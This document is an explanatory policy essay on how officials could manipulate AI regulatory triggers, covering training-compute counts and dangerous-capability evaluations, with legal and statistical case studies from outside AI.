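# How easily officials could manipulate different AI capability thresholds

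## What a capability trigger is and how an official could misuse it

A capability trigger is a rule that gives a government a power over an AI developer once an official finds that one of the developer's models has reached a stated level of capability or danger. The power may be mild, such as a right to see test results, or severe, such as a right to halt a model's release or take over the company. Triggers appeal to lawmakers because nobody can say in advance which model will turn out to be dangerous, or when, and a trigger lets the government wait for evidence before it acts. But an official who wants to punish or take control of a developer for political reasons could misuse a trigger by distorting the evidence to support the required finding, which is much easier with some kinds of evidence than others.

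The if-then form comes from the industry's own safety policies. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, traces it to early 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began asking developers to name the abilities they could not yet handle safely. If a model showed one before the safeguards were ready, the developer would stop. Governments meanwhile wrote rules around training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a former US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains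 that governments chose this indirect measure because people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is a number of operations. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold states a likelihood and a severity of harm, for instance that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The law ultimately aims to limit risk, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably. Compute is easy to count but a very rough guide to danger, and capabilities fall between the two on both counts. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute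 only to pick out models for a closer look, and would base decisions such as a pause on capability thresholds. They are concerned with accuracy, but the choice of measure also matters to an official looking for a pretext, meaning a stated reason that is not the real one, because measures closer to the danger itself take more judgment to interpret.

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in the autumn of 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The statement that thresholds should be verifiable by external actors had the highest average rating, 1.56. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set was second, at 1.54. Enforceability by government authorities scored 1.46. On average, respondents disagreed that governments alone should set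 thresholds (−0.42), though far less strongly than they disagreed that companies alone should (−1.43). When an official might misuse a threshold, enforceability adds to the official's power, while verification by outsiders limits it.

### The five parts of a trigger

Under an invented statute, the Network Safety Act, a government institute tests each new model against 100 simulated company networks. The Secretary of Technology may suspend a model's release for 180 days if the Secretary finds, based on the institute's written report, that the model can break into at least 50 of the networks without human help.

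| Part | What it settles | In the Network Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The quantity or judgment that counts | Networks, out of 100, that the model breaks into |
| Threshold | The level that meets the condition | 50 |
| Finder | Who makes the formal finding | The Secretary |
| Record | What evidence must support the finding | The institute's written report |
| Power | What the government may then do | Suspend release for 180 days |

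Each part of a trigger can be strict or loose independently of the others. A precise threshold gives little protection if the Secretary may write the record alone or disregard a careful one. A trigger that grants more power also gives the official more to gain from a false finding.

Some real arrangements leave parts of the scheme unstated. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) points out that the US administration had not published its framework for AI models by October 2026, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The Brennan Center (2026) had already suggested that June's federal ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 might preview how such oversight would work. Critics cannot check a finding unless the measure and threshold are public.

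### Five ways to misuse it

The crudest method is to invent data. For example, a model scores 30 on the institute's test, but the report lists 55. This is also the riskiest method for the official, who needs at least one accomplice at the institute and has no innocent explanation if someone finds the original logs.

Choosing favourable data is safer. Suppose a model breaks into each network with probability 0.45, independently of the others. Its expected score is 45, below the threshold of 50, but scores typically vary by about five points either way between runs, and a single run reaches 50 about 18 percent of the time. Over ten runs, the chance that at least one reaches 50 is about 87 percent. The Secretary then files only that run, and every number in the report is genuine.

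An official can also choose a favourable method. If a much weaker model succeeds on one attempt in ten against any given network, it scores about 10 with one attempt per network. If the institute allows ten attempts per network and counts any success, the expected score rises to 100 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 65. Both figures are accurate, and an expert could defend the second in good faith because real attackers try more than once. An official could similarly leave out a baseline. Painter reports that developers often ask whether a test shows added danger or merely something people could already do with a search engine. If free hacking software breaks into 60 of the simulated networks, a model's score of 52 is weak evidence of added danger, but the Act doesn't require the Secretary to mention the software.

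An official can redefine the terms of a trigger without changing the test itself. The Secretary might rule that a model has "broken into" a network once it obtains a single password, where earlier reports required full control, or lower the threshold to 40 a week before a particular company's release. Ordinary terms are often ambiguous enough to allow this. Schuett and colleagues note that some practitioners take "capability threshold" to cover a model's abilities together with its safeguards, while others could read it as abilities alone. If a statute doesn't specify which meaning applies, whoever applies the statute can choose.

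The fifth way is to enforce the trigger selectively, which requires no false or stretched evidence. Suppose four developers have models that score 56, 57, 58 and 61, all above the threshold, and the Secretary suspends only the second. The finding about that model is true, and anyone who reruns the test will get much the same result. The abuse is in sparing the other three, which a finding about one model doesn't show.

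American law has a famous example in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, an 1886 Supreme Court opinion that FindLaw reproduces. San Francisco required the consent of its board of supervisors for a laundry in a wooden building, and about 310 of the city's 320 laundries were wooden. The board refused Yick Wo and some 200 other Chinese owners, and granted all but one of the other petitions. Yick Wo's building was wooden, but he held a licence from the fire wardens and a certificate from the health officer. The Court held that officials had applied a law fair on its face "with an evil eye and an unequal hand". It could infer hostility because the pattern was so large, with 200 refusals while 80-odd laundries carried on undisturbed. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. If an official suspended one company out of four, there would be no such pattern, and the official could nearly always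 name some difference between that company and the others.

### Pretext, mistake and precaution

A finding can be false without being a pretext. In *Cunningham v. Austin*, a dispute over a promotion at the Defense Department, the appeals judge St. Eve (2025) restated the usual test in American employment law, under which a pretext is a lie or a "phony" reason, and a reason that the decision-maker honestly believed is not a pretext even if it was foolish or baseless. The same distinction applies to triggers. The finding is an honest mistake if the institute misconfigures its simulated networks and the Secretary believes the resulting score of 58, but it is a pretext if the Secretary asked for the easier configuration to get that score.

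A pretext can also rest on adequate evidence. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) was a Supreme Court case about a plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The Secretary of Commerce said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The majority held that the evidence supported the decision but still sent it back, because the only stated reason "seems to have been contrived". Commerce staff had gone from agency to agency looking for someone to request the data, and the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed an interest only after the Secretary called the Attorney General.

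That ruling gives a developer only limited protection. The proof came largely from more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, and the majority said that judges rarely see such a record and rarely should. It also held that an unstated political motive does not invalidate a decision that also has a genuine stated reason. An official who dislikes a company but has a real safety concern about its model is therefore fairly well protected. The opinion also lists decisions not to enforce among those that courts traditionally leave to agencies, which protects an official's choice to spare some companies when applying a rule selectively.

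Justice Thomas, dissenting in part, warned that political opponents can easily generate accusations of pretext. That warning applies here because any suspended developer has a reason to allege political motives, whether or not there were any. A measure that is hard to manipulate therefore protects honest officials as well as developers.

It is harder to distinguish a pretext from genuine precaution than from an error. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) urge developers and governments to build margins of safety into their thresholds and to lean towards safety when data are scarce. Under the Network Safety Act, a Secretary might find that a model with a score of 46 "can" break into 50 networks because a single run may understate its ability by several points. This is defensible if the Secretary states the uncertainty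 openly and treats every model that scores 46 alike. But an outsider who saw only one case could not tell whether the Secretary was acting in good faith.

A legislature can reduce the problem by building the margin into the threshold in advance, setting it at 40 instead of 50, so that nobody adds the margin after seeing how each company's model scored. Koessler and colleagues defend limits fixed in advance on similar grounds. They worry that companies will otherwise decide in hindsight that whatever risk they have taken is acceptable. An official can also decide in hindsight that the risk a company has taken is unacceptable.

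### Officials and developers want opposite errors

Much of the concern about thresholds is that a developer who faces suspension wants a low score. Schuett and colleagues asked their experts about seven possible challenges. The list included companies downplaying risks, which scored 1.44, but not officials exaggerating them.

Defences against manipulation by officials often conflict with defences against manipulation by developers. If only the developer keeps the logs of a training run, an official who invents a higher compute count risks the developer producing the logs to disprove it. But the developer can also understate the count without anyone outside knowing. If a closed government laboratory does the measuring instead, the official can hide things and the developer no longer can.

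The conflict is sharper over elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. Too little effort makes a dangerous model look safe. Painter explains that developers have based their safety arguments on inability, which testers showed by giving the model harder and harder tasks until it failed, and that such arguments are becoming difficult to make. A legislature worried about evasion will therefore let testers remove safeguards, supply tools and try as often as they like. This is sensible protection against a developer who conceals an ability, but the same freedom turned a score of 10 into 65.

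### Six tests of manipulability

A measure's manipulability is how easily, and with how little risk of exposure, an official can get a false or stretched finding from it. Six tests show how manipulable a measure is.

1. Who holds the raw data? If the institute has the only copy of the test logs, it can alter them or pick among them without fear of contradiction. A second copy with the developer, or with a court, changes that.

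2. Can an outsider reproduce the reading? This takes access to the model and the test, and freedom to publish the result. It also takes somebody willing to do the work. Painter worries that developers could publish detailed evaluations that, in effect, no one reads, and a government's report could meet the same fate.

3. How many judgment calls does the reading contain? Five open yes-or-no choices about method allow 32 versions of the same test. An official needs only one of them to come out above the threshold.

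4. What does a false reading cost? Forging a log means recruiting accomplices and probably breaking the law. Asking the institute to use the ten-attempt rule costs an email.

5. How likely is exposure, and how fast? The Secretary of Commerce announced the citizenship question in March 2018, and the Supreme Court rejected the explanation for it in June 2019. A 180-day suspension would have run its course twice over by then. Unless a court steps in early, a developer can win the argument after losing the market.

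6. Does the measure tell one leading developer from another? When four companies score between 56 and 61, the Network Safety Act lets the Secretary suspend any of them, and nothing in the record explains the choice. A measure that spreads the companies further apart leaves less room for favouritism of this kind, though it also lets whoever sets the threshold place it just beneath one company's score.

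## Training-compute counts

Training compute looks like the hardest trigger measure to manipulate, because it is a count of operations that were physically carried out. Suppose the Network Safety Act had no hacking test and instead let the Secretary of Technology suspend any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary could no longer choose among test runs, but someone would have to estimate the total, because no meter displays it. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers under the AI Act describe the two usual methods of estimating training compute.

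### Two ways to count

The first method works from the model's design. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to correct the parameters takes about four more. So:

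training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The second method works from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If a developer runs 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 60 days at 35 percent utilisation, the total is about 9.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two methods give matching results, and the model is roughly a tenth below the threshold.

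A Secretary who wants the model above the threshold could easily put it there by changing one assumption. The hardware method gives 1.04 × 10²⁶ if utilisation is assumed to be 40 percent. Keeping 35 percent and adding 15 percent for training after the main run gives the same figure. Neither assumption is far-fetched. In two of its worked examples, the Commission knew only the number of chip-hours and assumed 50 percent utilisation, which would put this model at 1.3 × 10²⁶.

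If the developer can prove how many parameters and tokens it used, it can answer with the other method, which puts the useful work at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and implies utilisation of about 35 percent. The Secretary might still reach a higher total by counting repeated calculations. Developers short of memory often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. At the extreme, they repeat the whole forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight and the total the chips performed to 1.2 × 10²⁶. The Commission tells developers to exclude this repetition, but a statute that says only "operations used in training" would let the Secretary include it.

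The formula based on design can also overstate compute. It suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token, but many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. If a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 200 billion of them on each token, training on 30 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Putting the full 2 trillion into the formula gives ten times as much. Any specialist would spot this error, and the result would not match the hardware count, so inflating the figure this way is a poor choice for an official who expects scrutiny.

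There is also a physical limit to how far the Secretary can stretch the estimate, because utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent. If the developer had used 15,000 chips for the same 60 days, even perfect utilisation would give only 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. To put that model over the threshold using the hardware method, the Secretary would have to overstate the number of chips or days, or add computation from somewhere else.

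### What goes into the count

Officials can often raise the count more easily by adding computation from outside the main training run, because modern training has no obvious beginning or end. After the main run, called pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. They also use models to write synthetic training data, train small models to imitate larger "parent" models (distillation), merge the parameters of several models, or start from a model that another company has released.

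The European Commission has settled many of these questions for the AI Act. Its general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

| Computation | Counts under the guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, reinforcement learning and other updates to the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes |
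| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Earlier training of models that the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training a separate reward model that scores answers | No |
| Safety tests, and failed experiments whose results the developer discards | No |

These rules can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the developer in the example had its 500-billion-parameter model generate 15 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth as part of its training data. Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If all of that compute counts, as the Commission requires, the total rises from 9 × 10²⁵ to 1.05 × 10²⁶. If only the compute used to generate the kept tokens counts, the total is about 9.2 × 10²⁵, still below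 the threshold.

Distillation can change the count much more. A model with 50 billion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If its parent model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an official who adds the parent's training gets a total 16 times as high. The Commission prevents this by excluding the parent's training, though the compute used to run the parent to generate private training data still counts.

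The guidelines also include a rough test for companies that modify someone else's model: a company becomes responsible for the result only if its own training used more than a third of the original's compute. Suppose a start-up takes a free model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to modify it. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, but the start-up used less than a third of the original's compute, so it doesn't have a provider's duties. Without such a rule, an official could attribute the whole total to the start-up, to the original developer, or to neither.

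In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, which would leave an official far fewer choices. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and that fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model, usually adds only about 1 percent. They also argue that re-measuring every modified version would be a great burden. But they wrote before developers put so much computing into reinforcement learning for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so a count that omits this training is now less complete. Even when they wrote, the largest addition they knew of for a language model was about 14 percent, enough to put the 9.1 × 10²⁵ model over the threshold.

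Fixed rules still leave some error. The Commission lets developers use any estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent and document their assumptions. A model reported at 9.1 × 10²⁵ could therefore have used anywhere from about 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁶ leaves it unclear whether the model passed 10²⁶.

Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting is "not critical", because the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the leading developers pass through the uncertain band in a little over five months. Their argument is good if crossing the threshold only brings a duty to report, since a developer loses little by reporting a few months early. It is weaker if crossing it allows a suspension, because a hostile official needs only one finding and can act while the target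 is inside the band. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the whole margin of error to lie above the threshold. The Secretary would then need an estimate of at least 1.43 × 10²⁶.

### Who can check the count

A training run leaves evidence in several places, and each kind settles a different part of the calculation.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Can outsiders check it without the government? |
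|---|---|---|
| Developer's training logs | Parameters, tokens, running time, utilisation | Only if the developer opens them |
| Cloud bills | Chips rented, and for how long | Only if the developer or cloud company releases them |
| Chip purchases | The most chips the developer could have used | Partly, from company announcements and filings |
| Power use | How hard a site was working | Partly, where utility or permit records are public |
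| Satellite images | A site's size and when it was ready | Yes, commercial images are on sale |

The easiest evidence to get, such as power bills and photographs, gives only an upper limit on training compute. In the worked example, if each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling, the site's 50,000 chips need 70 megawatts. A Secretary who alleged that the developer had used 200,000 chips would have to explain where another 210 megawatts came from. But power bills and photographs don't show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, or which model they were training.

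Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute, but sometimes only roughly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated GPT-4's at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the hardware and the length of the training run. For Mistral Large, it divided the reported cost of training by the price of renting chips. When developers disclose too little for either method, it infers compute from a model's test scores. Epoch AI tested this last method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the threshold were 10²⁶, an official could have cited that range to support a finding that the model was above it or below it.

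Outsiders working alone can therefore expose a tenfold exaggeration but not one of 15 percent. Exposing the smaller exaggeration requires the developer's logs, which a developer wrongly accused of crossing the threshold has good reason to release. If the official claims the logs were doctored, a second record helps. Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. That protection is weaker for developers who own their data centres, because no separate company has billing records of their use.

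The European procedure also makes exaggeration harder, because the first number comes from the developer. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ or learning that it will, report its estimate to two significant figures and describe its method. An official who wants a higher number has to dispute that estimate. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model is not among the most advanced. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must show the developer a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. But the developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, without a count above the threshold.

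Developers must make their first estimate before the main run starts. This is useful for early warning, but there are no logs yet to check the estimate against. If the Secretary could suspend a model because its developer planned a 70-day run, nobody could disprove the finding by measurement, and the developer might have meant to stop at 60 days if results were good.

### How well compute tracks danger

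The case for using compute is mainly practical. Compute is a single quantity that developers can estimate before training and outsiders can verify. Heim and Koessler think that risk estimates, tests of a model's capabilities and "effective compute" (the raw count adjusted for better algorithms) are better guides to risk but much harder to measure. The number of users would help to identify widely used models, but nobody knows it before release. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold spares small companies. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, renting the chips for a 10²⁶ run cost about $70 million.

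They add that compute is hard for developers to game. A developer can lower its score on a particular test without making the model much less capable, but using less compute with the same methods generally makes the model worse. Officials face a similar limit. The Secretary can raise a model's test score by allowing more attempts, but cannot change how many operations the developer ran in training, only how they are estimated and counted.

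The weakness of training-compute counts is that they track danger imperfectly. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these connections is loose, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Some abilities appear suddenly, and performance on a few tasks has worsened as models grew. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whose 2024 critique they answer, doubts that compute tracks risk well enough to serve as a threshold and warns that such thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler expect the link to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

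Evidence from 2025 supports part of the critics' case. In Epoch AI's check of its own method, the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B scored on tests like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though it had used only 7.9 × 10²⁴. Its compute was therefore below the European threshold even though it performed like a model above it. DeepSeek-V2 performed like a model trained with more than four times its compute. These estimates come from test scores and carry the errors already described, but Epoch AI expects steadily improving algorithms to produce gaps in this direction.

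Reasoning models further weaken the link between training compute and capability, because they use extra compute each time they answer. For this reason, Epoch AI did not try to infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from their scores. It judged that OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, including o4-mini, were probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The original GPT-4 was trained with more than that, yet o4-mini is far better at mathematics. A model's performance can also vary with how long its user lets it work, while its training compute stays the same.

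Because training compute is only weakly linked to danger, an official could use it as a pretext. The Secretary could find that a harmless model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and suspend it, without making a false statement or stretching an estimate. Using compute only as an early filter, as Heim and Koessler also recommend, would give the official much less power to abuse. They accept some precautionary measures at that stage, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

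### When every leading developer is over the threshold

The number of companies that a threshold covers changes quickly. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. At that time, a 10²⁶ threshold would have applied to only one known model, from one company, even if a legislature had chosen it for sound technical reasons.

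By mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10²⁶. The 33 came from all the best-known American developers, several Chinese companies, France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These extrapolations range from 10 models in its cautious scenario to 80 in its aggressive one for 2027, and from 61 to 528 for 2030. The counts include only models that are publicly known and important enough to enter Epoch's data. The number rises quickly in every scenario. In the central one, only 11 models a year use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run by 2030, so most models above 10²⁶ FLOP would be far behind the leaders.

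Once every leading developer is over the threshold, the count is as open to selective enforcement as the hacking test was. If four companies have models at 2, 3, 4 and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the Secretary suspends only the second, a more accurate count doesn't help that company, because nobody disputes the number.

Raising the threshold would make it selective again, but whoever raises it could then choose which companies it covers. A threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ covers only the fourth company. Heim and Koessler explain that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold over time, since less compute then produces the same capability. Reasons to raise it include cheaper computing, which would otherwise bring smaller companies under the rules, and evidence that models above the threshold are fairly safe. These are all sensible reasons, and at most times at least one will support the change an official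 wants. In Europe, the Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ threshold through a further legal act, though the change applies to every developer. A schedule fixed in advance, such as a set yearly increase, would leave less room to target a company whose latest count is already known.

### Numbers that officials had reason to bend

Outside AI, governments have often tied money or promotions to an official number, and the results show how officials behave near a threshold. After its 2001 financial crisis, for example, Argentina issued securities that would pay out in years when its gross domestic product (GDP) exceeded a stated level and grew faster than a stated rate. For 2013, the required growth was 3.22 percent. The government's statistics office produced the figures, and the finance ministry decided whether a payment was due.

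In March 2014 Argentina's statistics office switched from measuring GDP in 1993 prices to measuring it in 2004 prices. Growth for 2013 was 2.93 percent on the new basis, and the ministry decided that it owed nothing. The office had stopped publishing the old series after the third quarter, but an expert for the investors estimated that growth on the old basis was 4.91 percent. London's High Court ruled for the investors in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (Picken, 2023). After such a switch, the contract required the growth threshold to be recalculated separately for each year, which made the threshold for 2013 1.26 percent on the new basis. Argentina owed about €1.33 billion across all the securities.

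Picken resolved the case on the wording of the contract and did not decide whether Argentina had acted in bad faith. He thought it undesirable to rule on so serious an allegation against a state unnecessarily. Argentina could also give a respectable reason for the switch. The International Monetary Fund had demanded new base prices since 2011, because it believed that the old method overstated GDP, and had formally censured Argentina in 2013 for its delays. The new series was probably more accurate. A government can thus save more than a billion euros by adopting a better measure at a convenient time, and its motive would be hard to prove. It would be similarly hard to prove why an official widened the definition of training compute just before a company's release.

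The investors won because the contract specified how to handle a change of method and they could rebuild the missing figure. Argentina told the court that it had destroyed the data needed to complete the old series for 2013. The investors' expert used the three published quarters and filled in the fourth from the same office's monthly index of economic activity. The investors also had enough money at stake to keep litigating. The payment had been due in December 2014, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal only in June 2024, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities* (2024).

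Chinese city officials controlled the instruments that measured their cities' air quality. The central government graded cities partly on their number of "blue-sky days", when the air pollution index was 100 or lower. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automatic monitors received full marks for air quality if more than 85 percent of its days qualified. Cities reported their own readings, and their officials' careers depended partly on the grades.

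Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, examined daily data from 2001 to 2010 and found suspicious readings in about half the cities. They used confidential figures for 113 cities on the pollutants behind the index. Their test compares how often readings fall just below the cut-off and just above it. Officials can clean the air by closing factories, but they cannot control the weather well enough to keep readings just below the cut-off, so the frequency of honest readings should not drop suddenly above it. Many cities had such a drop for coarse particles, the pollutant that most often prevented a blue-sky day. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which rarely affected the result, did not show the same pattern. Ghanem and Zhang describe the evidence as suggestive, since they had no independent readings for comparison and a few cities would fail the test by chance.

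They also identified a way to cheat without inventing readings. A daily average for particles needed only 12 hours of valid readings, so a city could discard its worst hours and blame faulty equipment. The anomalies were most common on clear days with little wind, when a slightly false number would be hardest to notice. An official who adjusts utilisation from 35 to 40 percent would be doing something similar, because the change is small and within the range experts consider normal.

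Better instruments reduced the manipulation of pollution data. Greenstone, He and colleagues found that reported pollution rose after the central government installed automatic monitors that were harder to tamper with, although satellite measurements showed no change in actual pollution. But officials could still interfere with the equipment. In Xi'an, the authorities arrested five environmental officials for sabotage that included stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors (Caixin Global 2017).

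Neither of the methods that exposed manipulation of the Chinese readings would transfer fully to AI. The statistical test needs thousands of readings, and only a few dozen models are near any compute threshold. Satellites that measure haze over a city cannot count the operations inside a building. But Chinese officials were manipulating their own cities' numbers, and nobody there had both the true readings and a reason to publish them. An official who inflates a developer's compute count has to contradict a company that keeps its own records and has much to gain by releasing them.

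## Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. It measures danger more directly than a compute count does, and it can catch a dangerous model trained with too little compute to reach a compute threshold. But unlike the number of operations in a training run, a model's score has no single true value, because it depends on how the testers run the test. Those testers may work for an official who wants a particular result.

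### From the first task to the verdict

Suppose the institute in the Network Safety Act tests a new model. Its staff choose the simulated networks and which version of the model to test, draw out its best performance, score it, and compare the score with what people or other models can do. The Secretary then declares whether the model meets the threshold. At every step, an official could push the result up to put a targeted developer's model over the threshold, or down to keep a favoured developer's model under it.

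| Step | Makes the model look more dangerous | Makes it look less dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Choose tasks | Networks with old, well-known flaws | Hardened networks with guards on watch |
| Choose the version | Safeguards removed | The public product, which refuses |
| Elicit | Many long attempts with good tools | One short attempt |
| Score | Partial progress counts | Only a complete break-in counts |
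| Compare | With a novice working alone | With an expert, or a rival's model |
| Declare | "Danger cannot be ruled out" | "Danger has not been shown" |

What a score means depends on the tasks testers choose. Tests of hacking ability often use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must find a string of text hidden behind a deliberate flaw. A model can be good at these and still fail against a company whose security staff are watching. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences to assess whether AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure the abilities they are meant to. They warn that weak links between tasks and abilities can lead to policies that lack solid evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that researchers nevertheless tend to treat a benchmark score and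 the ability as the same thing. An official who does this is following common practice, so it is hard to tell when they are using the score as a pretext.

The version tested matters because developers train their public products to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. Testing the public product shows what an ordinary user can get, while testing a version without safeguards shows what someone could get by stealing the model or using a jailbreak (a technique for getting past the safeguards). An official could report results from the version without safeguards as if they described ordinary users, or remove the safeguards for only one developer's model. One of the American cases discussed later involves a disputed report of a jailbreak. If anyone can download a model, testing it without safeguards is usually more realistic, because users can train it to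 stop refusing.

### How far elicitation moves a score

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser or having it write 100 answers and pick the best. They measured each gain by the extra training compute needed to match it. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while any extra training typically cost less than 1 percent of the original run. The survey relied on other people's experiments, so Davidson and colleagues had limited confidence in each figure. Still, a tester's methods can evidently affect a model's test results as much as large differences in training compute.

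The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured the effect of letting models work for longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in five of those attempts it was told whether each answer it submitted was right. The token limits were far higher than usual.

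| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

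The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks, and the gains on them varied widely between models. Raising the limit hardly changes scores on some benchmarks, so an official can't get whatever score they want that way alone.

Results on hacking tests depend on how many tokens a model may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the best recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million raises the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. If a statute set its threshold at eight hours, a tester could put the same model on either side of it by choosing the limit. AISI has good reason to use the lower limit sometimes. It explains that recent models otherwise succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon,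 and that the lower limit keeps models comparable even though it understates their abilities. An official could therefore cite AISI's practice to support either limit.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. If the threshold were 20 percent, the Secretary would need a limit of about 14 million tokens for that model to reach it. That limit would be easy to defend because it is well within the range AISI uses. The runs would also be cheap, since AISI's cost about $10 each on average even with a limit of 50 million tokens.

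More attempts can have a larger effect than longer ones. Suppose a model breaks into a given network on 2 percent of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 87% |

If the institute counts any success, 35 attempts per network are enough to give this model an expected score just over 50 out of 100. That score is fair for an attacker who can try thousands of companies and loses little with each failure, but someone attacking a single well-guarded power station may get only one attempt before the guards notice. Real attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes, because a model that lacks a piece of knowledge on one attempt will still lack it on the next. McFadyen and colleagues used a stricter rule when they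 counted which tasks a model could do, requiring success in at least two of five attempts. This model, which succeeds on 2 percent of attempts, would pass that test on a given network about 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if one success in five were enough.

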